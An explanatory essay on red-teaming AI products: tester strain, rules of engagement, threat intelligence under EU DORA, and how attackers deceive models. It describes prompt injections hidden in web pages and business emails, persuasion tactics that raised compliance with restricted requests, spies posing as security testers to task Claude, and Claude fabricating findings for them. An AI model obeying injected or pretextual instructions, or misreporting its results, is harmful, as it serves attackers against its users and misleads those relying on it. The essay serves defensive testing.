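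Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, explain why red teaming may be harder to bear than content moderation. A moderator mostly looks at disturbing material that somebody else made, whereas a red teamer has to play the racist or the abuser, get the model to produce the material, record how harmful it is and start again. Red teamers have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not prevent this. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. The participants still showed physical signs of stress, though less strongly when they could communicate with the learner only by text. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that doing the job well also increases the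 exposure, because a red team succeeds by finding more and more harmful output.

Some testers find the work rewarding, and Pendse and colleagues report that those in an Anthropic study felt positive about it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people from South Korea's regional universities, which many Koreans look down on, to draw out a model's prejudice against people like them. The participants experienced stress but also gained a sense of agency, and they used their own experience of discrimination to find biases. However, the researchers had excluded applicants with certain symptoms of trauma, and each participant did only one session of about two hours, whereas employees may do this work for months.

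None of these studies measured whether strain makes a team miss attacks. If it does, the most likely reason is turnover. When testers leave after a year, they take what they have learned about the product with them, and their replacements have to start again.

### Rules of engagement

Even a team with time, money and support has to accept some limits. Google's AI red team imitates spies, criminals and malicious insiders, but its rules of engagement forbid some of what these attackers do. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes the main limits, listed in the first column below.

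| Google's limit | A real attack that it rules out | What a team can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages | Breaking into a supplier and getting in through its software | Start inside Google's systems, as if the supplier's software were already hostile |
| Don't bribe, coerce or threaten anyone | Paying or blackmailing an employee for a password | Give a tester that employee's access and see how far it leads |
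| Never touch real customer data | Stealing a customer's private email | Attack synthetic accounts |

Google describes using synthetic accounts. The other two substitutes are common in computer security, where testers call this starting point an "assumed breach". Google does something similar when its traditional red team helps the AI red team reach an internal system and attack from there.

The limits exclude attacks that really happen. The Russian-speaking extortion operation that attacked about thirty AI companies in 2026 had first stolen access keys from an AI vendor. A red team at one of those companies could not have broken into the vendor to see whether this would work. It could have pretended to have the keys already and measured the damage, but it would not have learned how easily an attacker could get them. Similarly, giving a tester an employee's password doesn't show whether the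 employee would sell it. The mailbox in a synthetic account is probably tidier than a real one, which may hold ten years of newsletters and forwarded arguments, and an email assistant may behave differently when it reads all that.

These limits are still justified. Suppliers have not agreed to be attacked, and an attack could harm their other customers. A red team that blackmailed a colleague as a test would harm that person and probably commit a crime. Reading customers' private email would invade their privacy whatever the team's motives. Employees who fear their own red team may also stop telling it about their mistakes.

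Google's rules also require the team to keep a detailed log of each exercise. The log protects the testers, helps the blue team tell an exercise from a real attack, and lets both teams review afterwards what the defenders missed. A company could also list in each report the attacks that its rules excluded, such as bribery, so that managers who read that nobody got in would know which attacks had not been tried.

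### Teams that can delay a release

Most of the red teams in the Chinese interviews had little power, but some American companies have acted on internal tests at considerable cost. In February 2025, a trial suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic was about to release, could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five members of the company's frontier red team studied the results for hours and still weren't sure whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release by ten days, according to a summary of a TIME investigation in the Ukrainian publication Hvylya. The Next Web reports that in April 2026, after internal testing, Anthropic announced that another model, Mythos, was too powerful for public release.

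In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in the company's safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the pause may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

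Some months earlier, executives at the same company had put the release date ahead of two employees' warnings. By August it had suffered an incident and had evidence that a model might cross a threshold the company had set in advance. The threshold probably helped, because executives find it harder to dismiss a finding when the company has already written down what such a finding would mean.

These delays don't show that companies listen to red teams in general. All three cases concerned dangerous abilities, and a company that calls its model too powerful to release is also advertising it. A company gets no such benefit from announcing that a stranger's email can take control of its assistant. Companies are also more likely to publicise a warning they heeded than one they ignored.

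Employees can still see dangers in their own company's products. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Anthropic has given some staff a formal way to object. When it published a risk report in April 2026 with some passages blacked out, it showed those passages to an internal Stress-Testing Team, planned to show them to some external reviewers, and said it would ask both groups whether the redactions were appropriate. This makes it harder to hide an awkward finding from the staff, although it doesn't let them stop a release.

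Competition can weaken whatever power internal red teams have. In 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to promise only to match competitors' safety efforts, according to The Next Web. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under such a policy, a red team that asks for a month's delay may have to argue that a rival would wait too.

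## How well can defenders think like attackers?

Even a red team with plenty of time and supportive managers consists of people who are not criminals or spies. The usual advice to them is to "think like an attacker", which can mean three things. It can mean knowing the methods that attackers use. It can also mean wanting what an attacker wants and working within the same limits of money, time and fear of arrest. Or it can mean noticing a use for a product that its designer never intended.

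With the email assistant, a defender who knows that scammers hide instructions in messages knows their methods. The defender also has to understand scammers' aims and constraints to see why one with a million addresses would choose a cheap attack that rarely works over an expensive one that often does. Spotting an unintended use means noticing, for example, that an assistant that tells strangers when its owner will be back from holiday also tells burglars which house is empty.

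An insider can learn methods from threat reports, courses and practice, although the knowledge goes out of date. An insider can also learn about attackers' aims and constraints but can't have the same ones, because a tester on a salary loses nothing when an attack fails. Practice probably also helps people notice unintended uses of a product, but knowing what the product is for may make those uses harder to notice. One researcher in the Chinese interviews suspected that knowing how a model was trained has a similar effect on testers.

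### Imagining and asking

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 psychology experiments on whether people understand someone better when they try to take that person's perspective. Nearly all of them compared a group told to imagine themselves in the other person's position with a group given no special instructions.

In the first 15 experiments, 1,476 participants judged strangers. They tried to identify emotions from photographs of faces, eyes or postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, or judge whether someone on video was lying. In the next nine, people predicted the tastes and opinions of a romantic partner or a stranger, and business students predicted what the other side thought just after they had acted out a performance review together.

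Imagining the other person's view did not help. With strangers, it made people slightly less accurate overall, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though few of the individual experiments showed a clear effect. In the next nine experiments, accuracy fell slightly on one of three measures and did not differ on the other two. When Eyal and colleagues described such experiments to 336 people, 68% predicted that the group that imagined the other person's view would do better.

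Participants told to take the other person's view reported working harder at it. They relied less on the assumption that others think as they do, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

In the last experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others, in a group added for this experiment, spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

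| What the person did first | Answers exactly right, out of 20 | Answers they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined their partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the ten odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the ten even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about all 20 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Someone choosing at random would get about three right. The gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, but those who imagined their partner's day were also further off on average, and that difference was statistically significant. Asking clearly helped, but only with the statements the couple had discussed. Eyal and colleagues had chosen statements unrelated to each other, so an answer to one gave little clue to the rest. People's confidence hardly differed between the groups, so those who had imagined their partner's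 day had no sense that they were doing badly.

### From couples to attackers

These couples were not adversaries, and a red team has advantages that they lacked. It can test each guess on the product straight away, whereas the participants got no feedback. It also needs only to find an attack that works, not to predict what a typical attacker would do, so a wrong guess about what spies want may still uncover a real weakness.

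There is less research on opponents, and the results are mixed. Eyal and colleagues cite a study in which negotiators who took their opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. In other studies, taking the opponent's perspective improved the outcome of a negotiation, though possibly because it made the negotiators more cooperative rather than more perceptive.

The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether testers can learn attackers' methods or spot unintended uses, but they do give reason to worry that testers will misjudge attackers' aims and constraints. A team that discusses what a spy would want from its product is doing roughly what the second group in the table did, and may end up just as confident.

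Asking is harder when the other person is a criminal, who may be unreachable or may lie. Defenders can instead use court records, captured logs and conversations with former criminals. Microsoft's red team has hired people who had been in prison. But if the result for half the statements also applies here, a former scammer will be a good guide to scams but not much help with espionage.

### Things that would never occur to you

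In a 1987 chapter, "The Role of War Games and Exercises", the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him" (reprinted with the surrounding argument on the blog Conversable Economist, 2020). He was defending war games. An analyst working alone can examine only the moves he thinks of, but in a game somebody else makes a move he had not thought of, and he has to deal with it.

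Schelling had defended such games for decades. In 1964 he debated their value with Robert Levine and William Jones in a series of drafts circulated inside RAND, according to A Horse of Peas' *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Games drew interest partly because the nuclear standoff was so new that earlier wars seemed a poor guide to it. Companies that release a new kind of AI product are in a similar position, because nobody has attacked such a product before.

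The red team already acts as the opponent for the people who build a product. But its own list of attacks also has gaps, and the same people won't fill them by brainstorming for longer. Schelling's argument is a reason to add someone who thinks differently.

A team can at least measure its gaps afterwards. It could keep a dated list of every attack it considered, including those it had no time to try, and check newly reported attacks on similar products against the list. If half are missing, the team isn't thinking of enough attacks, but if nearly all are listed and untested, it needs more time or a better way to choose which attacks to test first.

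### What real attackers did to a phishing detector

Academic researchers also have to guess what attackers will do, and for years many guessed that attackers would use *gradients*. A gradient shows how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Suppose a detector scores a picture of a web page from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. The picture has 10,000 pixels, and turning any pixel from black to white would move the score up or down by 0.01. An attacker who knows which direction lowers the score for each pixel can change every pixel by half a percent of that range, which nobody would notice, and lower the score by 0.5 (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005). If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.005.

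Gradient attacks are powerful, but they normally require access to the model's internals. At a seminar in July 2022, people from industry told academics that real attackers simply guess instead of using them. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) checked this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* by searching a public database of AI incidents, and found no evidence of a real attack that used gradients.

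They then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to spot phishing pages, which imitate well-known sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, most of which looked unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 of the remaining pages by hand and found the simple alterations to logos and images already described, which phishers have known for decades.

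The sample came from pages that the detector could not classify with high confidence, which the company passes to human experts. It would therefore miss a gradient attack that worked perfectly, because the detector would have classified the page as harmless with high confidence and no expert would have looked at it. Apruzzese and colleagues are careful about this, and in their slides they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

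A detector is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block attacks that rely on large numbers of attempts. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made the difference.

Cost also matters, but researchers rarely measure it well. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of those gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. Counting time can change which attack ranks best. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible, the winning team needed 320 attempts but submitted last. The third-placed team needed 608 but submitted first, so a criminal who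 pays by the hour might well prefer that team.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report similar experience with newer models at Microsoft, where basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. They add that an attack that works on a model alone may fail against the finished product. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to get past systems that detect network intrusions.

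### What attackers type

The best recent evidence on attackers' methods comes from the logs that coding assistants keep of what their users type. Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected many of these logs from machines that attackers had used. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, reports no sophisticated tricks for getting past the models' safeguards. Most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. When one model refused, its user switched to an uncensored one. Another model objected to flooding websites with traffic to knock them offline, but only after it had helped build the tool.

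Microsoft's red team had anticipated this kind of trick. When it built an automated telephone scammer, it got the model to cooperate by assuring it that no users would be harmed. Insiders can evidently learn attackers' methods, at least when the methods are this simple.

The logs are also biased, because they come from attackers careless enough to leave them where Talos could find them. They show people using AI as a tool, and someone trying to take over an email assistant may work differently. Attackers who use simple methods to persuade a model can also run sophisticated operations. Talos found that skilled users built far more capable software than novices did, and Google Threat Intelligence Group has described attackers who now run teams of AI agents. A red team that assumed attackers generally keep things simple would test the methods of persuasion but neglect the software and AI agents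 used alongside them.

### Assuming the worst

A red team could answer that none of this matters much, because it doesn't need to imitate anyone. On this argument, it knows the system's internals, so it can look for the most damaging attack possible, and no real attacker could do more damage than that.

A red team looks for the most damaging attack that its test allows. No real attacker limited to the same attacks can do more damage than that one, however clever or rich. This is a strong argument, but it holds only if the test includes what real attackers would do, the team measures the kind of damage they want to do, and the team actually finds the most damaging attack.

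*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that attackers who don't use gradients would follow much the same strategy as those who do, except that they would choose their changes at random and keep the best. It reasons that these attackers should generally need more attempts to get the same result, so a system that withstands the gradient-based attack should also withstand theirs.

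Thinking like an attacker worked very well against defences for image classifiers. These defences were meant to stop tiny changes to a picture from causing a model to mislabel it. Some of them made the gradient, which standard attacks rely on, useless without removing the underlying weakness, so those attacks failed and the defences looked strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) described three ways around this problem and used them to get past seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year.

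This required no knowledge of criminals, because everyone agreed on the attacker's aim (a wrong label) and limit (a change too small to matter to a person). The rest took mathematics and skill. Skill mattered even for people who knew the system, since most designers of the nine defences had overestimated the protection despite knowing their own systems completely.

### When the attacker wants something else

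*Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported on a hacking group that had hidden a request about nuclear weapons in its malicious code. Security staff now use AI models to read suspicious code, and the group wanted to interfere with that, presumably by making the model refuse to continue reading.

Even a red team that knew every detail of such a model could easily have missed this attack. It would have looked for inputs that get the model to explain nuclear weapons and counted each refusal as a success for the defence. But this attacker wanted the model to refuse, so the attack would have scored zero on the team's measure of damage, *D*.

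The team can't work out the hackers' aim by studying the model, but once somebody points it out, assuming the worst becomes useful again. The team can then redefine damage as any failure to finish reading the code, and with its inside access it will probably find more ways to cause such a failure than the hackers did.

A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to fool a person. For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a real company's detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled nearly everyone, including computer experts, while most people easily recognised others as fake.

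Suppose one page has a 90% chance of passing the detector but fools only 5% of the people who see it, while another has a 30% chance of passing and fools 80%. The first succeeds against 4.5% of its targets and the second against 24%. A team that tests only the detector would rank the first page as the greater danger, although the second is about five times as effective.

Researchers have made this mistake often enough for others to complain about it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks that various publications had called "real-world". Some would not have achieved a realistic attacker's goals. Academics had carried out others, and it was unclear who else would have a reason to try them.

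Some attackers of AI products don't care about the model's output. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different models. The intruders collected passwords and keys, and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Even extensive work on jailbreaks would not have prepared a company for these attacks.

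Defenders can also fail to foresee an aim because the person who has it is not a criminal. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the prompts were part of the company's measures against abuse. Few red teams would have listed a cloud provider protecting itself as a possible source of injected instructions.

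### How European finance does it

Banks have the same difficulty, so the European Union requires some of them to base their tests on evidence about real attackers. Under Articles 26 and 27 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms that the authorities select must carry out a *threat-led penetration test* at least every three years, unless their authority sets a different interval. The test imitates the methods of real attackers who threaten that firm, and it runs on the live systems behind the firm's important services.

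A threat intelligence provider first studies who is likely to attack the firm, what they would want and how they have attacked others. The provider turns this into scenarios, and the testers carry them out. The European Commission's detailed rules from 2025 require the attack to last at least twelve weeks. Afterwards the firm must send the authority a summary of the findings and its plans for fixing the problems.

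All testers need a good reputation, proven expertise, insurance, and either certification or a formal code of conduct. They also have to provide an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of the test. A firm may use its own employees, but only under further conditions:

- The authority has approved the use of internal testers.
- The authority has checked that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest in both the design and the execution of the test.
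- The threat intelligence comes from a provider outside the firm.

Firms that use internal testers must bring in external ones for every third test. The largest banks, which EU law classes as "significant", must use only external testers.

The requirement for outside intelligence fits the psychological evidence well. Insiders still carry out the attack, which they can learn to do, but they no longer decide what the attacker wants, which people judge badly by imagination alone. There is little evidence yet on how well the law works, because its first three-year cycle has not finished.

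### What AI companies could borrow

An AI company could use outside threat intelligence without waiting for a law. This would cost much less than outsourcing the whole test, and the company would not have to show its model to anyone. Large developers already gather intelligence, but mainly by watching accounts on their own products. A provider that works for many companies would also see attackers who have never used a given developer's products.

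The check on conflicts of interest would also be useful, since managers in the Chinese interviews often pressured their testers. But it needs an authority with the power to ask questions and the knowledge to judge the answers. Banks have had such supervisors for generations. A company that wrote its own rule and checked its own compliance would lose most of the benefit.

The rule about using outsiders for every third test would need a different schedule for AI companies. A bank with an internal team that is tested every three years could go nine years between external tests. A company that releases a major model every three months and tests each one would bring in outsiders every nine months, which seems more sensible for products that change so fast. The twelve weeks would be harder to fit in, since they would take up nearly all the time between releases.

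Other parts of DORA fit AI badly. Threat-led testers attack live systems, but the most important tests of a dangerous model take place before anyone can use it. Intelligence about attackers also doesn't help testers find failures that harm users with no bad intent, such as a person in distress who gets a bad answer from a chatbot.

The greatest difficulty is that threat intelligence describes past attacks. Criminals have long attacked banks, so a provider has plenty to work with, but a new kind of AI agent has no such history. The Commission's rules call for at least three scenarios and make some allowance for this problem by letting one depart from the intelligence and feature an invented attacker whom the firm might face in future. A company launching a product that nobody has attacked before might instead want one scenario from the intelligence and two from people whose job is to invent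 attacks.

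## Why does changing social engineering make tests hard to design?

*Social engineering* means deceiving or pressuring a person or an AI system into acting wrongly. The false story or identity behind it is called a *pretext*. Testers who invent an attacker must also invent a pretext, which is often the easiest part of an attack to change. A criminal who may search for months for a new software flaw can write a new pretext in an afternoon.

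An attacker can deceive an AI system, as the scammer did by hiding instructions in an email, or use one to deceive people, for example by having it write the scam. A company should test for both, but the tests have little in common.

| | Deceiving an AI system | Using an AI system to deceive people |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of the lie | An email assistant | Someone who answers the phone |
| What the attacker wants from the model | An action or answer it should refuse | Convincing words, in large quantities |
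| Sign of success | Private data leaves the mailbox | The person hands over money or a password |
| What the test needs | A copy of the product, which testers can reset and attack again | People, who become suspicious once they have seen the trick |

### From commands to business emails

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as social engineering because a third party misleads the model into doing something its user did not ask for. Early attacks were as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include a direct command to any AI agent that visited the page, and models that had not seen such attacks in training often followed the command.

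As models became better at ignoring bare commands, attackers began to disguise the commands as ordinary business. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside security researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email looks like a follow-up to a restructuring meeting. Among routine tasks, such as finishing some job descriptions, it asks for an employee's name and address. It adds that the assistant is fully authorised to handle such records and should submit them to a "compliance" system, which belongs to the attacker. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time.

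That rate applies to one email combined with one user request. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee process. The email was written to look like such a source, so the request suited the attacker very well. OpenAI warns users that broad instructions make it easier for hidden content to mislead an agent. If the user had only asked what time a meeting started, the attack might have failed far more often. A red team therefore has to vary the user's request as well as the hostile email. Twenty requests and 50 emails make 1,000 combinations, and the team has to run each one several times because a model's behaviour varies between runs.

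The 50% success rate is not typical of attacks on ChatGPT either. OpenAI writes that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. But a red team that tested only bare commands in 2025 would have had no reason to expect a rate anywhere near 50%.

### Posing as security testers

Attackers also lie to models directly. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also built software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave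 the jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and the group broke into a handful of its targets.

The pretext was plausible because real security testers ask for the same scans. It is also easy to use, and the attackers whose logs Talos collected often simply said they had permission.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the spies had to check everything. A red team has to check too, because if it counts every confident answer as a successful attack, it will record some successes that would not have helped a spy.

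### Seven ways to persuade a model

Psychologists have studied for decades how people get others to comply with requests, and some of the same methods work on language models. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of persuasion from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Each persuasive message had a matching control. For example, one message said that a famous AI developer had promised the model would help, and its control attributed the promise to a man who knew nothing about AI. The model complied with 33.3% of the control requests and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

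GPT-4o mini is a small model that does not reason before it answers. In a follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested three models that do: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked for help making six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, for a total of 126,000 (3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500). Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the control.

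| Principle | How the researchers used it | Insulting the user, one model (2025) | Making regulated substances, three models (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Get the model to do something milder first | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Unity | Claim a family bond | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |
| Social proof | Suggest that others do the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Authority | Bring in a famous expert | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
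| Scarcity | Suggest that time is short | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Liking | Praise the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | Do the model a favour | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |

The effect in 2026 was less than half as large, but this doesn't prove that models have become twice as hard to persuade, because the request, the wording and the way the researchers rated answers had all changed. The researchers had also chosen substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so that persuasion could change the answer. The results therefore don't predict what would happen with a request that a model refuses every time. Also, none of the three models tested was its maker's most powerful.

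Still, compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The models sometimes detected the tactic, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to flatter it.

The row for scarcity shows how much results can vary between two tests of the same principle. In 2025 the researchers told the model that it had only 60 seconds to help, and compliance rose by 72 percentage points. In 2026 they sent a technical request implying that a computer system was about to restart, and compliance rose by only nine points. Some of the gap may come from the different models and requests, but Meincke and colleagues caution that the size of the effect depends heavily on how a tester words each principle. If one version of time pressure fails in a red team's test, another might still work.

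### The automated telephone scammer

Microsoft's red team built an automated telephone scammer to see how well a model could deceive people. The team wrote a prompt that deceived the model and described persuasion tactics to use on the victim, and the speech software let them control the tone of the voice. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. It showed that someone could build such a system from readily available parts, but the team did not measure how many people would fall for it.

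Even that measurement would not be enough to judge the danger. Suppose a human scammer calls 50 people a day and fools 2% of them, which makes one victim. Software that is only a quarter as convincing but calls 5,000 people a day fools 25. A test that compared the two callers only on persuasiveness would rank the software as the smaller threat. The red team also has to estimate how many calls an attacker could afford, and that number rises whenever the price of running a model falls.

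### Sham interviews and a hijacked AI tool

In October 2026 thieves stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after deceiving its engineers and using one of its AI tools against it. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer on the team that manages the wallets holding the exchange's currency downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the case said the attackers had advertised their version so that it appeared above the real one in search results. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he did and whom he worked with.

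Their next target was an engineer looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a "project director" at a nonexistent company contacted him in September. He went through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, and then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they began emptying the wallets, and they were still making withdrawals nearly four hours after the first theft. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

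Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the only new element was that the victim had an AI tool for the attackers to use. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says "None of it required a model" about the other steps, including the tampered software, the fake recruiter and the reused passwords.

Segal is probably right about most of it, since security experts had warned about sham job interviews for years. But Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, included "AI techniques" among the attackers' methods in Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026), and he may have meant more than the internal tool. Segal also has a commercial interest, because his company makes software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls. However, he mainly recommends running strangers' code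 only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards, and that advice would not help much to sell his company's software.

Press reports do not make clear whether the attackers tricked the AI tool or simply gave it orders from a computer it trusted. If they tricked it, a red team should test how easily other stories would deceive it. If they gave it orders, the tool may have worked as designed, and the team should test how much damage an attacker could do through it with one engineer's account. A team that tested only whether the tool resisted suspicious messages could have given it a perfect score and missed the attack.

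### Fixed test sets go stale

The simplest test for social engineering is to run the same list of known attacks against every new version of a product. This takes little effort and shows whether an old weakness has come back. But the attacks' success rate estimates the real risk only if the list resembles what attackers send.

Suppose the list contains only bare commands, and the email assistant obeys 2% of them. But four-fifths of real attackers have switched to plausible business emails, which work 40% of the time. The true success rate is then about 32% (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.4), while the test result is still 2%. The score may even improve over the years, because developers train their models to resist known attacks.

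Attackers also change their methods in response to a particular defence, which security researchers call an *adaptive attack*. The Binance attackers, for example, moved on to another engineer after the company replaced the first one's computer and credentials. The attacks that beat seven of nine defences for image classifiers were adaptive too. People resist a persuasion tactic better once they recognise it, so persuaders make it subtler. Meincke and colleagues think the same is likely to happen with language models.

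A red team can imitate this by telling its testers how the defence works and letting them revise each failed attack. It should then report how often attacks succeed after one attempt, after ten and after fifty. If a filter stops 98% of first attempts but only 60% of attacks revised twenty times, it will deter a casual scammer but only delay a patient spy. AI models can do some of the revising, which makes such tests cheaper.

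The drawback of adaptive attacks is that the result depends on who revises them. If the success rate falls from 40% to 20% in a year, the product may have improved, or the best tester may have left. A company can keep a fixed list of attacks to check that old faults haven't returned, and use adaptive attacks to find new ones, but it shouldn't treat the two success rates as measures of the same thing.

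### A lie can look exactly like the truth

Suppose the email assistant reads a message from a consultant who asks for the staff list, "as agreed on Thursday". The assistant should help if the user did agree to this, but if nobody did, the message is an attack. The wording is the same in both cases, so a filter that examines only the message must either block both or let both through.

Companies sell "AI firewalls", filters that sort incoming content into attacks and ordinary material before an agent reads it. OpenAI writes that these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognizing one has become as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to check it.

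Attacks are also rare compared with honest messages. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of honest messages will raise about 100 false alarms for each attack, even if it catches every attack. Users will soon turn the filter off or stop reading its warnings. A test with equal numbers of attacks and honest messages would hide this problem, because the same filter would look 99.5% accurate.

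In a better test, the team builds two mailboxes that differ only in whether the conversation on Thursday took place, and sends the same message to both. The assistant should hand over the list only if the conversation happened. The team has to count refusing the genuine request as a mistake too, or a product could pass by refusing everything.

Building the mailboxes is a lot of work because a lie about Thursday is plausible only among other conversations. The team has to invent weeks of ordinary correspondence and keep it consistent. Some relevant facts will never be in a mailbox, such as an agreement the user made over the phone. The assistant's best option is then to ask the user, so the scoring needs to count that as a correct answer.

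The same problem arises when a user tells a model that they are a security tester. The conversation alone can't prove the claim, because a spy could write the same messages. The developer could check it by other means, such as asking for proof that the network's owner has agreed to the test. A red team would then have to test that check too, including with forged proof.

### Deception takes time

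In the commitment part of the 2026 persuasion experiment, the models complied with 47% of direct requests. When the researchers first asked an easier, related question and got an answer, compliance rose to 83%. Single-message tests can't detect this, although the attack needs only one extra message.

Other deceptions last much longer. Claude kept track of the spies' work across sessions that spanned several days, and no single task revealed the operation. Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. A red team that showed Claude the tasks one at a time and asked whether each was acceptable would have learned little about how the attack succeeded or why it ended. To learn that, it would need to run the whole sequence against both the model and the company's monitoring, and record how much the attacker achieved before being detected.

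The Binance attackers worked for about five months, longer than most red teams can spend on one test. A team can shorten the work by testing each stage separately, starting from an assumed breach, but multiplying the stages' success rates understates the risk if attackers can retry. Suppose an attack has four stages and each works 10% of the time. With one try at each stage, the chance of getting through all four is 1 in 10,000. With 20 tries at each stage, the chance is about 88% for any one stage (1 − 0.9²⁰) and about 60% for all four.

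Even 60% may be too low, because attackers learn from each stage. The thieves probably found it easier to choose their next target after seeing the first engineer's computer. A team would miss this advantage if it tested each stage with different testers who didn't share what they found.

### Testing on people

A red team can repeatedly deceive a copy of an email assistant without hurting anyone, but testing whether Microsoft's automated caller works requires calling people who believe the call is real. Asking for their informed consent in the usual way would warn them to expect a scam and make them harder to fool.

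Researchers can partly get around this. Draganovic and colleagues, for example, did not tell their participants that the study was about phishing. A company could ask volunteers to agree to an unannounced security test within the next three months, end each call before anyone pays or reveals a password, and explain the test afterwards. The results would still be imperfect, because people who have agreed to a surprise test are probably more alert than usual, and the people whom scammers most often ruin may be the least likely to volunteer.

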